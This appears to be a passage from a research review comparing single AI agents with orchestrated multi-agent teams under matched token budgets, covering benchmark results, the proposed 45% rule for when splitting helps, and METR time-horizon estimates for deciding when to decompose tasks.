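Splitting helped only with the smallest budget, which was too small for either system to reason usefully. The text that workers pass to each other may also have served as extra reasoning at that budget. At every larger budget, the single agent did better on average by a few points, though for some individual models the difference is small enough to be chance.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let C be everything a single agent can read, M the messages that pass between the parts of a split system, and Y the correct answer. The messages are made from C, so they can't contain more information about Y than C does:

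I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A perfect reader of C could always write the same messages for itself and answer from them. But the inequality describes only the best possible reader. Real models can be distracted by a long text, so a good set of messages may be more useful to them than the full context.

To test this, they corrupted the context for Qwen3-30B. The single agent was still ahead when random tokens replaced 30% of the context, but the sequential system did clearly better at 70%. Masking the tokens had a similar effect. However, the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which is closer to what an agent finds in real search results.

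The two systems often failed on different questions. At 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 33% of the questions correctly as a single agent and 29% with sequential steps, but at least one of them was right on 39%. Choosing the better method for each question would therefore have gained six points over the single agent. In 23 of the 124 cases where only the single agent was right, the correct answer had appeared in the split system's reasoning but was missing from its final answer. The ROMA paper warns that its Aggregator can cause this kind of loss.

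The budgets were upper limits, which the systems didn't always reach. Gemini's single agent did better than the split system with only about half as much visible reasoning. The experiment is weak evidence about tasks that need tools or long documents, because each question was only a few lines long and splitting had no long context to reduce.

### When the parts are independent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range of work in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, comparing single agents with four kinds of team across six tests and nine models. They ran 260 combinations with matched reasoning budgets. In the team most like a planner with executors, an orchestrator divides the task, checks the workers' results and combines them. The table shows average scores out of 100.

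| Test | Work | Single agent | Orchestrator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 35 | 63 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information in web pages | 32 | 32 |
| WorkBench | routine office tasks | 63 | 62 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software | 52 | 51 |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line work | 34 | 28 |
| PlanCraft | crafting in Minecraft | 57 | 28 |

The financial tasks divide naturally. For a question about a merger, one worker can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can look at the effect on its operations, all without waiting for one another. A single agent with the same budget covered each source less thoroughly.

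In PlanCraft, each action changes what the agent can do next. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six pieces of diorite on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team had one worker research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The first two did almost nothing useful, since a lookup takes one action and the inventory is always visible. All four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent in PlanCraft, in relative terms.

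ADaPT, THREAD and Recursive Agent Optimization did all gain a great deal from splitting Minecraft-style crafting tasks, but they split by ingredient, so that each subtask produced something the next one needed. ADaPT also split only after an attempt had failed. The PlanCraft team divided a three-step job by role before attempting it. The single agent was also much stronger, at 57% compared with 19% for ReAct in the original TextCraft experiment. The PlanCraft result is evidence against a bad split of a task the agent could often do already. It doesn't show that sequential tasks never benefit from splitting.

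Checking the workers' outputs also mattered. In one kind of team, workers never communicated and the system joined their outputs without checking them. This team's average success rate was 37.0%, compared with 46.3% for the orchestrated team and 46.6% for the single agent. The paper also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in the unchecked team and 4.4-fold in the orchestrated one, but these figures are estimates of extra work taken from the transcripts. Measured by finished tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

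The budgets may not have been equal in every sense. Kim and colleagues report that single agents had about three times as many successes per token as orchestrated teams, although the two succeeded about equally often. If both had used the same total number of tokens, their successes per token would have been nearly equal too, so the matched budget apparently left out some tokens, perhaps repeated prompts and messages. If so, the teams used more tokens than the single agents and still did no better on most tests.

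### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from these results: extra agents help if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and tend to hurt otherwise. For software and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test.

The exact threshold is less certain than this suggests. It comes from dividing two estimated effects, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for all the results coming from only six tests. The 16 combinations had only 20 tasks each, so each score could be off by about 20 points. Some of the averages also don't fit the threshold. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored well below 45%, but the orchestrated team did worse. On WorkBench, the single agent scored well above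 45%, but a team whose members discussed their answers did slightly better.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a second agent that used the database, and a third that advised on company policy. All three shared one allowance of output tokens, which the researchers set based on how many the single agent had used. They preregistered the design and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models.

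In the main analysis, the team's success rate was on average 28 points lower than the single agent's. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it then used 5.5 times as many tokens. The policy adviser was supposed to prevent wrongful changes to the database, but it did not measurably reduce them.

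Yang and Shi disclose a serious flaw in the design. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. They built a corrected version but didn't run the full experiment with it. Some of the team's 28-point loss may therefore come from bad handoffs, the problem that ReCAP's restated plans were meant to solve. The result also varied with the model that played the customer. In one case, the team tied the single agent under one simulated customer and beat it by ten points under another.

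### What an equal budget leaves out

Whether two budgets are equal depends on which tokens count. In the customer-service pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. Yang and Shi counted only written tokens because a limit on the total would mainly have penalized the team for reading the same instructions several times.

On a long task, counting only reasoning or output tokens understates the benefit of splitting, because it misses most of what separate contexts save in rereading, as in the RobotUse experiments. Splitting is therefore most likely to save more tokens than it adds when the history is long and the parts need little of it. With a short question, there is hardly any history to reread, and every handoff adds tokens.

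Splitting can also save output tokens. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) reports a preliminary observation, not a controlled test, from hard competition mathematics. A strong model such as Gemini 3 Pro often needed an allowance of more than 20,000 tokens to solve a problem in one go, and could still run out. When split into subgoals, many problems took two to four steps of at most about 4,000 tokens each, or roughly 8,000 to 16,000 in total.

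Another way to use a larger budget is to attempt the whole task several times. Yang and Shi describe a 2026 study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a model that answered five times and took the most common answer, even though the teams cost up to ten times as much. Many papers on splitting don't include this repeated-answer baseline, although it is cheap to run.

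### Stronger models and longer tasks

As models improve, direct attempts succeed more often, and more tasks are worth trying whole. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle with the *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were still improving quickly and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

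An agent's horizon gives a rough estimate of which tasks it should split. If the agent has the same chance of failing in each hour of a task, as in Ord's simple model, its success rate on a task of length T is 0.5^(T/H), where H is its horizon. In the opening example, trying first was more efficient if the success rate was above 0.4, which holds for tasks up to 1.32 times as long as the horizon. That limit is about six and a half hours for Opus 4.5, which has a five-hour horizon, and about 16 hours for Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon. It would therefore be more efficient to split a ten-hour task with Opus 4.5 but to try it whole first with Opus 4.6.

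Reliability is a stricter requirement than cost. By the same calculation, an agent with a 12-hour horizon reaches a 95% success rate only on tasks that take about 53 minutes or less. Someone who needs that rate on a longer task still has a reason to split it and check the parts. Very long chains also need error correction even with better models. A model with 99.999% reliability per step would almost never complete MAKER's million moves correctly unless something caught its errors.

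The comparisons on equal budgets partly support the idea that better models need less splitting. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to help less as the single agent got better. Tran and Kiela tested several generations of Gemini without a limit on thinking. Stronger models improved both the single agent and the team, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. Yang and Shi's results varied too much between models and tasks to show whether the team's disadvantage depended on the model's ability.

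The horizons are uncertain. Cotra gives a wide range for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the rate of growth hardly changed under different assumptions. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human working time were consistently too high or too low.

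Everyday work may also be much harder for models than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on their own AI use. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times those seen at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. If real projects are this much harder, splitting will remain useful for far shorter tasks than METR's horizons suggest.

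The rapid gains are also mainly in tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse at work that takes judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful. Splitting on demand can't easily make up for this weakness, because an executor that can't tell a useful evaluation from a useless one won't report a failure.
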